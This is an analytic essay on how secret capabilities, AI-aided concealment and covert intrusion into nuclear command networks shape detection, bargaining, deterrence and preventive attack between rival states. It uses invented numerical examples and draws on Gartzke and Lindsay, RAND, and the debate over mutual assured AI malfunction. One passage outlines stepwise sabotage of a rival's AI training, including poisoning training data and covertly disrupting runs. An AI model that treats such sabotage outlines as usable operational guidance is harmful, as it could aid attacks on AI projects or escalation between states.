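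P is the state's ability to avoid detection and D is the ability of others to detect it. Today P is 20 and D is 50, on a scale that Allison and Herzog invented. P rises smoothly at first and then levels off at 120, because commercial companies keep improving the technology until it meets physical limits. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained broader powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. The chance of detecting an attempt is

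0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D))).

The chance of detection is about 98 per cent if P is 10 points behind D, 55 per cent if they are equal, and about 12 per cent if P is 10 points ahead. It never falls below 10 per cent, because Allison and Herzog assume that even the most careful programme may be detected. They also assume one attempt every 20 years on average. In some scenarios this rate can rise up to fourfold, because states that expect to stay hidden are more tempted to try.

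The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years. "Ordinary upgrades" add 5 points to D in year 3 and another 4 in year 7. "Large upgrades" add 12 points in year 1, 10 in year 3 and 10 in year 6, and also make detection more sensitive to the gap between P and D.

| Doubling time for P in its early growth | Ordinary upgrades | Large upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more states tempted | Large upgrades, more states tempted |
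|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Large upgrades to detection work very well if concealment improves slowly but hardly at all if it improves very fast, unless more states are tempted to try. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fast case, governments would do better to restrict the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

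Much of this follows from the assumptions. With one attempt every 20 years and a 10 per cent minimum chance of detection, the result cannot exceed about 36 per cent, so the 33 per cent in the fastest scenario is close to the maximum. The doubling time of 7 months comes from trends in AI capability, but an AI model that is twice as capable does not necessarily make a nuclear programme twice as easy to hide. The formula also implies that others would be virtually certain to detect an attempt today, which seems too optimistic given how long Iraq's programme escaped notice. The paper says that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but under its own formula this change reduces the expected number of undetected attempts by only about 6 per cent.

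A's secret AI work might at first be harder to detect than a secret nuclear programme. A nuclear programme needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large or give off detectable traces. A may already own all the chips it needs, for reasons nobody would question. But the assumption that detection improves only in steps may be too pessimistic, because B's intelligence services can use commercial AI models to sort satellite images and intercepted messages.

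### How long do new models stay unknown?

Companies usually know about their own models well before the public does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its system card, and released it about seven months later, in March 2023, though one case is weak evidence of what is typical. Companies have commercial reasons to announce a good model. A military programme has no such reasons and could stay silent for much longer, as GCHQ did with public-key cryptography.

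Information tends to leak as more people are involved. Testers, suppliers, cloud providers and partner companies may learn that a model exists. The NSA's test of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, became public because a senator mentioned it at a hearing. If B heard a similar remark about A's military, B would learn that A had a strong model, but not which of B's own systems to repair.

### What B learns from finding nothing

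Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A has a secret programme to track B's submarines. B searches for it and finds nothing. How much this should reassure B depends on how likely the search was to find the programme if it existed.

Suppose A has a programme in 20 out of 100 situations like this one. If B's search has a 70 per cent chance of detecting a programme that exists, B finds 14 and misses 6. B therefore finds nothing in 86 situations, and A has a programme in 6 of those, or 7 per cent. If the search has only a 20 per cent chance of success, B finds 4 programmes and misses 16. B then finds nothing in 96 situations, and A has a programme in 16 of those, or 16.7 per cent. That is close to the original 20 per cent, so B has almost as much reason to worry as it did before the search.

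| Chance of detecting a real programme | B's belief before the search | B's belief after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 7% |
| 20% | 20% | 16.7% |

The 70 per cent figure might suit a search for a large new data centre, and the 20 per cent figure a search for a small team using chips that A already owned. Both figures are invented. The example also assumes that B never raises a false alarm. If innocent activity looked suspicious in 10 per cent of the cases without a programme, there would be 8 false alarms. With the weaker search, only 4 of B's 12 alarms would then be real, so even after an alarm, A would probably have no programme.

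B can search again. Four independent searches, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, would lower its belief to about 9 per cent if they all found nothing. But if all four use the same satellites and A's team works underground, the last three add almost nothing. B would do better to combine satellites with informants and intercepted messages, because A is less likely to have hidden from all of them.

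B also has to guess how good its searches are, because it can count the programmes it has found but not the ones it has missed. If B believes its search has a 70 per cent chance of success when the real figure is 20 per cent, it will put the danger at 7 per cent instead of 16.7 per cent.

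## How does an advantage the other side cannot see change deterrence?

A state that overestimates its ability to find a rival's hidden capabilities will be overconfident in their next dispute. Whether this leads to war depends on what each side would accept instead of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) shows that under very broad conditions, two rational states could agree on a settlement that both would prefer to a risky and costly war. He then asks what could stop them from reaching it.

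Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational states go to war instead of reaching a bargain. They may have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may also face a commitment problem, in which one side cannot trust the other to keep a bargain that would suit them both.

States cannot solve the problem of private information by talking, because a weak state will make the same claims as a strong one to win more concessions from its rival. As Game Theory 101's *How does incomplete information cause war?* explains, an over-optimistic state may then demand too much, and a rival that is tougher than expected refuses and fights. A state with a clandestine capability has a further reason to mislead, because proving its strength would destroy the advantage.

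### A dispute over an island

Suppose A and B both claim an island worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever wins. B thinks A has a 0.5 probability of winning. B therefore expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from a war, and would concede up to 60 to avoid one.

A has secretly found a way to delay B's warning reports, which raises A's true chance of winning to 0.8. A expects 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it will accept no less than 70. B, unaware of this, will offer no more than 60, so they fight.

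If B had known the true odds, it would have expected only 10 from a war and been willing to concede up to 90. Both sides would have preferred any settlement that gave A between 70 and 90 to a war. If A had received 80, for example, each side would have been 10 better off than it could expect to be after fighting.

A could try to get such a settlement by telling B about its method, but B would start repairs. If these cut A's chance of winning to 0.55, B would expect 35 from a war and concede at most 65. That is less than the 70 A expects from fighting now, so A keeps the secret. The two could still settle at 80 if B promised to leave the flaw open, but A has no reason to trust that promise. This commitment problem gives A a reason to keep its information private.

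Whether A and B fight depends on how large their disagreement about the odds is compared with the cost of war. They disagree by 0.3, which is worth 30 on a prize of 100, and a war costs them 20 together. If it cost each of them 15 or more, they could settle without A revealing anything. A could also gain from disclosing its advantage if it still had a better than 0.6 chance of winning after B's repairs, because B would then concede more than 70. That fits Green and Long's view that a state can more safely reveal a capability its opponent will be slow to counter.

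### Secret access to nuclear command networks

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, apply this reasoning to cyber operations against nuclear command and control. They start from the fact that nuclear weapons are unusual, because a state can show a rival its missiles without making them much easier to stop, and one missile that gets through can destroy a capital city. Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph their bases. Gartzke and Lindsay think this openness helped keep the peace, because both superpowers had a similar idea of what a war would do to them.

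In cyber operations, by contrast, A cannot prove that it has access to B's systems without helping B cut off that access. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem and compare it to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor. Japan could not warn the United States that it was able to attack the fleet, because the Americans might then have dispersed their ships.

When state A secretly breaks into state B's nuclear command network, A sees no need to back down in a crisis. Neither does B, because it still trusts its deterrent, and it escalates much further than it would if it knew about the intrusion. Many earlier studies focused on what B might do after discovering an intrusion, such as launching its weapons before it lost the ability to do so. Gartzke and Lindsay consider an undiscovered intrusion more dangerous, because a state that learns of its own weakness may decide to compromise.

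They sort the possible results of a crisis by whether A has working access, whether B detects anything, and whether B can fix it.

| | A has no working access | A has working access |
|---|---|---|
| B detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| B detects an intrusion it cannot fix | A can bluff, or B may launch early | A can coerce B, or B may launch early |
| B detects an intrusion and fixes it | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

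B may believe it has detected an intrusion that never happened, because its monitoring raised a false alarm or A planted false clues. Even a successful repair leaves B with evidence of A's hostile intentions. If B cannot repair its network quickly, A may be able to extract concessions, but B could go back on them once the network is restored.

Allies make the situation worse. An ally under B's protection may take risks that it would avoid if it knew how weak B's deterrent had become. A's allies, who also don't know about its secret access, may be alarmed by the risks A seems willing to take.

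Gartzke and Lindsay expect the greatest danger when a strong state faces a weak one, as the United States does with North Korea. The strong state is likely to get into the weak state's networks without being caught, and it has good reason to try, because disabling a small arsenal could save many of its own people if war came. But its secret preparations make war more likely, since the weak state does not know that it can no longer carry out its threats. Two states with good network defences are in less danger because each would struggle to get into the other's networks undetected.

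None of this work tests its claims against real crises. Gartzke and Lindsay do not analyze particular pairs of states, partly because the relevant facts are secret. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) repeats that secret operations can narrow or eliminate the range of possible settlements, but he also stresses how hard it is to gain remote access to a nuclear command system and control it covertly.

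### Canopy Wing

The best-known evidence that a state has prepared such an attack is Canopy Wing, the American programme against Soviet command networks. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, the leaked documents allegedly described plans to short-circuit communications and weapons systems with microscopic carbon fibres, and to block Soviet communications immediately before an attack so that the Soviet Union could not strike back. They also allegedly described plans to give aircraft and submarines false orders in computer-simulated voices, and to destroy command bunkers with precision weapons.

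Gartzke and Lindsay infer that the programme was meant to support a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces. Disabling Soviet networks without also attacking Soviet weapons would have achieved little, because Soviet commanders would have restored the networks and expected an attack. The Americans could have used the method only once, so they had a reason to use it in a massive attack but no reason to threaten to use it.

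An East German intelligence officer obtained the documents, allegedly from a source in NATO. Lindsay quotes Warsaw Pact officials who recalled that the programme "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". Green and Long think the Soviets may have fixed the weaknesses in their strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s.

The evidence comes from one side's spies, and historians have little to check it against. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer), a collection of East German intelligence documents, reports that most of East Germany's foreign intelligence files were destroyed just before German unification. It also reports that the Soviet and East German services had well-placed agents at NATO headquarters, which makes a leak there plausible.

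If the account is accurate, the United States was prepared to build and hide the kind of capability that Gartzke and Lindsay worry about. The account does not show that hiding the capability made war more likely. Canopy Wing is not known to have decided the outcome of any crisis, and the secret leaked before it could.

### If B suspects a hidden capability

In the island dispute, B did not suspect that A was stronger than it looked. Now suppose B does suspect this, and can make A one offer, which A must either accept or go to war. An ordinary A would accept 40, what it expects from a war at even odds. An A with the hidden capability would accept nothing below 70.

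B can offer 70 and be sure of keeping 30. Or it can offer 40, which leaves B with 60 if A is ordinary and with a war worth 10 to B if A is not. If *s* is the probability B gives to the hidden capability, the lower offer is worth

60 × (1 − s) + 10 × s = 60 − 50s.

This is more than 30 when *s* is below 0.6. B therefore offers 40 and risks war until its suspicion passes 60 per cent, and then it offers 70.

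| B's suspicion | B's offer | Chance of war, if the suspicion is accurate | What B expects to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 40 | 7% | 56.5 |
| 16.7% | 40 | 16.7% | 51.7 |
| 50% | 40 | 50% | 35 |
| 70% | 70 | 0 | 30 |

The first two rows use B's beliefs after a good search and after a poor one, when neither found anything. B makes the same offer in both cases, but if it mistakes the poor search for the good one, the risk of war is more than twice what B thinks.

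In the last row, A gets 70 whether or not it has the capability. If A lacks the capability, it gains 30 from B's mistake, so it has an incentive to encourage B's suspicion.

### Creating uncertainty on purpose

Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, explain why B may not know about the advantage. In their models, two states start with no private information, invest in their armed forces, and then bargain. If they fail to agree, they go to war, and the outcome depends on what each has built. Across a large class of these models, the states have incentives to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori use this result to explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and often disagree about which of them is stronger.

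The island dispute illustrates the idea, though it is much simpler than their models. Suppose the hidden capability costs A 20 to build, and B cannot see whether A has built it. If B expects A to build it, B offers 70, which A could accept without spending the 20. If B expects A not to build it, B offers 40, and A does better by building it and fighting, which is worth 70 − 20 = 50. A therefore wants to do the opposite of whatever B confidently expects.

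In the only stable result, both sides are unpredictable. A builds the capability with 60 per cent probability, which makes B's two offers equally good for B. B offers 70 a third of the time and 40 otherwise, which makes building and not building equally good for A. They fight when A has built the capability and B makes the low offer, so the chance of war is 0.6 × 2/3, or 40 per cent.

A expects 50 from this arrangement. If B could see everything A did, A would not build the capability and would get only 40. A therefore prefers secrecy, even with a 40 per cent chance of war. B bears the whole loss, since it expects 30 instead of 60.

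*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) argues that if a rival can see a military investment large enough to shift the balance of power, it can deter the investment by threatening preventive war, and peace prevails. A state may be tempted to go ahead if the investment is likely to stay hidden until it is complete, and then present its rival with the result.

More openness might not be enough to prevent war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, applies Fearon's two mechanisms to a race for superintelligent AI and puts more weight on the commitment problem. Even if the trailing side knew exactly how far ahead the leader was, it might not trust the leader to keep a bargain after winning the race.

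### Adding nuclear retaliation

In a nuclear war, each side could lose far more than an island is worth. If each stood to lose 500, both would accept any division of the island rather than fight, and the bargaining example could not predict which would give way. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore treat a nuclear crisis as a game of chicken, in which each side runs a growing risk of a war that neither wants and hopes the other will back down first. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, starts from the same game and presents its model as a first step towards more complete ones.

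Suppose the side that holds out gets the island, worth 100, the side that backs down gets nothing, and war is worth −500. If the risk of war is *r*, holding out is worth (1 − r) × 100 − r × 500. This is positive when the risk is below one in six, about 17 per cent. B assumes that A has the same limit.

But A has a secret method that might prevent B from retaliating. If the method works, A wins the war and gets the island without losing anything, but if it fails, A loses 500. A will run more risk the more it trusts the method.

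| A's confidence in its method | Highest risk of war A would run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 56% |
| Above 83% | Any risk, because A would rather fight than back down |

B enters the crisis thinking that A is as likely as B to back down first. B will back down at 17 per cent, unless an accident has already started the war, while A would have gone on. If B had known about the method, it might have given up the island at the start, without any risk of war.

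The table also shows why A's doubts are only partly reassuring. A would attack on purpose only if it were more than 83 per cent confident, and it may never be that confident in a first strike it cannot rehearse. But 50 per cent confidence is enough to double the risk A will accept, so a capability that A's leaders would never rely on for a planned attack could still make them more stubborn in a crisis.

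The numbers are invented, and both models treat the crisis as a single event, whereas real rivals may face each other in many crises. If A keeps holding out when B expects it to yield, B may become suspicious and search its own networks again. A may also prefer to give up this island and save its method for a more important dispute. Repeated crises could therefore make A more cautious, though they also give A more chances to overreach.

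### When uncertainty restrains both sides

Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that uncertainty must occur in peace as well as in war, since states that are uncertain whether they will fight must sometimes stay at peace. Knowing that two states are uncertain is therefore not enough to predict which of their crises will end in war.

According to research described in Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017), the older consensus about war between equally strong states is misleading because it ignores other states. Scholars had believed that two such states were more inclined to fight because neither could tell who would win.

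RAND researcher Edward Geist expects AI to help with military deception. His book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* argues that this could strengthen nuclear deterrence by making everyone less sure that an attack would succeed. If AI can fill an attacker's sensors with decoys and false signals, the attacker cannot trust what it sees, and fear of retaliation restrains it.

Gartzke and Lindsay concede that it may not be a problem if nuclear states fear their deterrents are incomplete, because the fear could make them more careful. But they expect states that have lost part of their deterrent to underestimate how vulnerable they are.

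Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear who is uncertain. Gartzke and Lindsay's attacker trusts its secret access while the target suspects nothing. Geist's attacker doubts its own information. The original island dispute, in which a war costs each side 10, can include both cases. Let *t* be A's confidence that its method works and *s* be B's suspicion that A has a working method. A will accept no less than 40 + 30t, and B will concede at most 60 + 30s. They have no acceptable settlement only if

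t − s > 2/3.

| A's confidence | B's suspicion | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Can they settle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 67 | 63 | No |
| 90% | 30% | 67 | 69 | Yes |
| 60% | 10% | 58 | 63 | Yes |

If A's confidence is below two-thirds, a settlement exists even if B suspects nothing. If A is almost certain, a settlement exists only if B is fairly suspicious. Even when a settlement exists, the two sides can fail to reach it, as happens when B gambles on a low offer.

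Geist's view therefore fits best when A has to find and destroy many hidden weapons, cannot test its plan, and faces an opponent that is good at deception. Heavier losses from war also reduce the danger of war, because they widen the range of settlements both sides would accept. Gartzke and Lindsay's view fits better when B has a small arsenal that depends on a few command links, and A has practised on a good replica of B's equipment. The danger is also greater when the island is worth a lot compared with what A expects to lose.

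AI could widen or narrow the gap between the two sides' beliefs. If A's AI system gives precise and convincing estimates, A's leaders may trust their method more than they should. But if news of what such systems can do makes B doubt its own networks, the gap narrows. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), a wargaming study, notes that the literature on cyber operations and nuclear weapons does not yet show which routes to instability are more likely.

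The formula uses A's belief about its chance of winning, whether or not that belief is justified. Suppose B has unknowingly fixed the flaw. A still thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, so it refuses B's offer of 60 and goes to war expecting 70. Its real chance is 0.5, so the war is worth only 40 to it.

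## What does suspicion of a hidden capability do, even if none exists?

A state can act on a false belief about its rival as readily as on a true one. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held three workshops where specialists in AI and nuclear security discussed how AI might affect the nuclear balance by 2040. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) conclude that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can actually do.

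Suppose state A has no special ability to find state B's mobile launchers, but B's leaders see how good commercial image recognition has become and conclude that A can find most of them. B may then build more missiles or change its rules for launching them, and A will have to deal with those changes.

According to Geist and Lohn, a capability that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that works, because B cannot dismiss it and A may trust it too soon. The workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes a new capability possible, when people are most likely to misjudge it. They disagreed about how likely such a capability was. Some thought that decoys and missing data would defeat even very good AI. Others pointed out that AI systems are easy to fool, for instance with changes to an image too small for a person to see. B has less to fear if it trusts its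 ability to fool A's system, whether or not that system exists. These opinions come from at most 50 people and were given well before today's models existed, but the point about perception does not depend on how good AI is.

### How a frightened state might respond

| B's response | What B hopes for | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Build more warheads and launchers | More of them survive an attack | A sees a larger threat and builds more too |
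| Send launchers and submarines out of their bases | A cannot find them all | A takes this for preparation to attack |
| Launch on warning | The missiles leave before A can destroy them | A false alarm starts a nuclear war |
| Let field commanders order a launch | B can retaliate even if its leaders are dead | More people can start a war by mistake |
| Sabotage A's AI projects | The feared capability arrives late or never | A discovers the sabotage and retaliates |
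| Attack A first | A loses the capability before using it | B starts the war it was afraid of |

The first response, building more launchers, can become very large. Suppose B wants 50 launchers to survive an attack. If it believes A can destroy half of them, it needs 100. It needs 250 if it believes A can destroy 80 per cent, and 500 at 90 per cent. A may not accept that B built 500 launchers only to retaliate. If A then starts a real programme to track them, B's mistaken belief would come true.

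B's choice also depends on which hidden capability it suspects A of having. Launch on warning makes some sense if B thinks A can find its launchers. But if B thinks A has broken into its warning network, launch on warning would mean relying on a system it distrusts, so B may prefer to give launch authority to commanders in the field.

In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, worries that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to question its warning. If B had also delegated launch authority, its safety would depend on many officers being as sceptical as Petrov.

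### Russian and Chinese behaviour

Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. According to Geist and Lohn, these leaders reportedly considered a system that would launch missiles automatically if it lost contact with them. They seem to have chosen instead a version known as Perimetr, which would pass launch authority to field commanders and keep a human in the decision. Specialists still disagree about how Perimetr worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

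In November 2015 Russian television briefly showed a slide about Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with an enormous thermonuclear warhead. Most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. Russia probably designed it as a last means of retaliation that could get around American defences, but some in the West saw a doomsday weapon. So even when a state reveals a retaliatory weapon, rivals may misread its purpose. Horowitz notes that people still dispute whether the drone, now named Poseidon, exists and how close Russia is to deploying it.

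Russia also returned to large silo-based missiles with its Sarmat, although it had once planned to give them up. Around 2000, Moscow thought mobile missiles would keep its deterrent safe. Geist and Lohn attribute the change to Russian fears that the United States could find the mobile missiles. A Sarmat in its silo would be unlikely to survive an attack without a working defence system, so Russia would be under pressure to launch early.

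These cases link Russian weapons to fear of a disarming strike, but they provide little evidence about AI. Perimetr is older than modern AI. Status-6 and Sarmat make sense as responses to American missile defences and accurate weapons, and Sarmat also replaces an ageing Soviet missile. Geist and Lohn count AI among Russia's worries, citing a debate in the Russian military press about the country's vulnerability, but AI's part in that debate is hard to separate from other concerns.

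The fear had some basis. In the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile launchers.

The evidence on China is thinner. Geist and Lohn write that both Russia and China appear to believe that the United States is trying to use AI against their nuclear forces, and that China's reliance on mobile missiles gives it reason to worry. China's move towards launch on warning fits this account, but a state with a fairly small arsenal might do the same if it feared accurate missiles and not AI.

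B can test part of its suspicion by looking at A's weapons. Even if A knows exactly where a launcher is, the launcher can drive away while the missile is in flight. RAND calculated that, with a flight time of ten minutes, A would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher. For 100 launchers, that means 300 to 500 warheads. One or two accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby could destroy a launcher, so B has some reason for relief if A has no such missiles near B's borders. However, A might move them there to threaten a smaller nuclear state, and B could not be sure they weren't also meant for its own launchers.

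### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

B might try to stop A from getting the capability instead of protecting its own forces. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They would do so because the rival could dominate them if it succeeded, or endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI. A state that expected sabotage would therefore hold back. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that such a regime may be the default, and that the threat of sabotage alone might lead countries to restrain themselves.

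The sabotage could escalate in steps. B would begin by spying. It could then use insiders to tamper with training data, or hackers to covertly disrupt the training. Because training runs are unpredictable, A might blame bad luck. If this failed, B could openly attack the cooling or power systems, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think A could not realistically avoid these attacks by building underground, which would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They also warn that even a rumour of such a site could cause alarm.

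AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress is more serious than the three acknowledge. B might attack too early because it overestimates A, or too late because it missed a breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this would be a problem in any race to superintelligence, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to be more open with each other. This is fair, but it leaves unresolved when B should act before that openness exists.

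MAIM also depends on projects being large enough to find, but a finished model may need only a container of chips to run. The threat of sabotage could therefore discourage A from training a very powerful model but do little to prevent military use of one it already has.

Another dispute concerns red lines, the points at which a state would act. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls MAIM's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could stop progress. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They report David Abecassis's objection that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. They answer that most projections give months to years, and that states could set earlier red lines with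 more transparency.

They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. The example is not very convincing, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A state also knows when it is attacking a power grid, whereas a company could hand its research over to AI gradually, with no clear point at which it crossed the line.

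In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford adds that a sabotaged state may not know who did it and may be unable to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on the state identifying the saboteur or retaliating. Under MAIM, rivals threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, which can discourage A even if A never learns who sabotaged it.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would discourage A enough, because a state that gives up its programme loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage. Suppose success is worth 100 to A, the programme costs 10, and B has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. Going ahead is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to A, while giving up is worth nothing. To deter A, B would need a better than 90 per cent chance of stopping the programme, or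 some further punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful because A must spend more on protection and may avoid the riskiest methods. In the example, spending another 10 on protection would remove A's gain.

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge, but B's tools for sabotage are often clandestine too, and B risks losing them by demonstrating them. B could threaten more visibly with missiles, but that would carry a much greater risk of war.

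### When would an attack look worthwhile?

B's decision depends on four quantities:

- *s* is B's belief that A has the dangerous capability or soon will.
- *r* is the chance that an attack would reach the programme and stop it.
- *L* is the loss B would avoid by stopping it.
- *C* is the cost of the attack, including A's retaliation.

An attack looks better than doing nothing when

s × r × L > C.

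Secrecy raises *s* because B has to guess what A is doing, but it lowers *r* because B may not know what to hit. Suppose *L* is 200 and B loses 50 by launching a missile strike.

| What B can see | s | r | s × r × L | Does a strike look worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site and its harmless purpose | 10% | 90% | 18 | No |
| The site but not its purpose | 50% | 70% | 70 | Yes |
| Neither | 60% | 10% | 12 | No |

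A is in most danger when it hides a site's purpose but not the site itself. This is also the easiest kind of secrecy to achieve with a large data centre. If B is right that such a site has a 50 per cent chance of being a threat, half of its strikes in these cases would hit a site that posed none.

Cheaper forms of attack need less suspicion. In the next table, *L* is still 200, and B has found the site.

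| B's action | C | r | Belief above which it beats doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 5 | 20% | 12.5% |
| Open cyberattack | 20 | 40% | 25% |
| Missile strike | 50 | 70% | 36% |
| General war | 400 | 90% | Never |

Covert sabotage can look worthwhile to B even when B thinks its suspicion of A is probably wrong. In this example, sabotage remains B's best option until B sees a 37.5 per cent chance that its suspicion is right, and a missile strike becomes the best option only above 50 per cent. Suspicion is therefore more likely to lead to sabotage than to war, though A may become more hostile if it discovers the sabotage.

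None of these attacks would help B much against a software exploit, because A can keep copies in many places. B would do better to search its own network for vulnerabilities and fix them. An attack makes more sense against something A cannot easily replace, such as a large data centre.

### Gradual and abrupt gains

How much B expects to lose by waiting depends on how suddenly AI changes the military balance. Pruet and colleagues imagine one state that leads in AI and another that is permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and the other state can attack the leader's AI capability or wait.

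If AI improves gradually, the trailing state does better by waiting than by attacking, and the results of waiting are tolerable. If a small improvement in AI could suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage, the trailing state has a much stronger reason to attack. In the example of the missile strike, suppose B expects to lose only 40 if it waits and the threat is real. Even if B is certain that the threat is real, the strike is worth only 0.7 × 40 = 28, less than the 50 it would lose by striking. If B expects to lose 1,000 instead, the strike looks worthwhile once B puts the chance that the threat is real above about 7 per cent.

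Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily good in a few narrow fields, such as cybersecurity. Within months, A might become able to break into B's command networks while its ability to find submarines hardly changed. B's loss would then depend on how much its retaliation relied on those networks.

B may not know which kind of progress to expect. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a very wide range of tasks. During that period, B could attack because it expects a sudden change that never comes.

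*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war, in which a state attacks to stop a rival from becoming stronger, and applies them to AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI, this research presents a dilemma, because experts who persuade leaders that AI will transform the world may also make an attack on a rival's project seem more reasonable.

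Past decisions give some reason to expect restraint. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not attack. It has attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to MAIM, but Iran could not reply with nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed rival could do far more harm in return, so preventive war between nuclear powers looks unlikely unless leaders think that waiting would be nearly as bad. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might come to think this if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

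### Confidence in retaliation

Horowitz argues that stability will depend mainly on how much nuclear states trust their second-strike capabilities. A state that expects its forces to survive has little reason to use AI in ways that could make a war escalate at machine speed, but one that fears losing them may accept unreliable automation because it thinks losing them would be worse.

He expects opinions of a new technology to pass through three stages. At first people trust it too much. After some failures they trust it too little, even though it is improving. With experience, their expectations come closer to what it can do. The first stage is the most dangerous for A and B. Both overrate A's tracking system, so A may take risks in a crisis and B may put an untested AI system in charge of warning.

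As evidence, Horowitz contrasts American caution about AI in nuclear decisions with Russian interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could find automation more tempting than states with safer arsenals. But he says there is too little experience so far to support even a weak empirical claim. He also offers another possible explanation for Russia's interest, that autocratic leaders may prefer machines because they distrust their own soldiers.

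Armed forces might also refuse dangerous automation even when they are afraid, because they want weapons that work and that they control. AI for nuclear warning would have to learn from simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones. American policy in 2022 required a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Even unjustified confidence can have this calming effect. If B wrongly trusts its forces, it will probably not change its launch rules, but the same mistake can lead it to hold out too long in a dispute. Horowitz suggests that states could agree to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, but he expects those least sure of their second-strike capability to be the least willing to sign.

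## What could an arms control agreement on AI verify, and what would escape it?

If A and B agreed to limit their military use of AI, each would need a way to check that the other was complying. Nuclear arms control offers two models, but Panda and James McKeon (2026) warn in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people who draw on nuclear history for AI often confuse them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards to check that a state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, and it tries to detect quickly whether enough material for a weapon has gone missing. In arms control verification, states that have agreed on limits judge whether the other parties are keeping to them. The Stimson Center contrasts the slogan of American-Soviet arms control, "trust but verify", with the safeguards inspectors' "never trust, just verify". Arms control verification can be very intrusive,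 as under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, or entirely remote, as with the sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests.

Most states under nuclear safeguards have promised to have no nuclear weapons, so for them diverting plutonium to a weapon is always a violation. A and B, by contrast, would keep their armed forces and go on using AI for translation, logistics and probably much else. Their agreement would have to specify which military uses of AI it forbids, and inspectors would have to recognise those uses.

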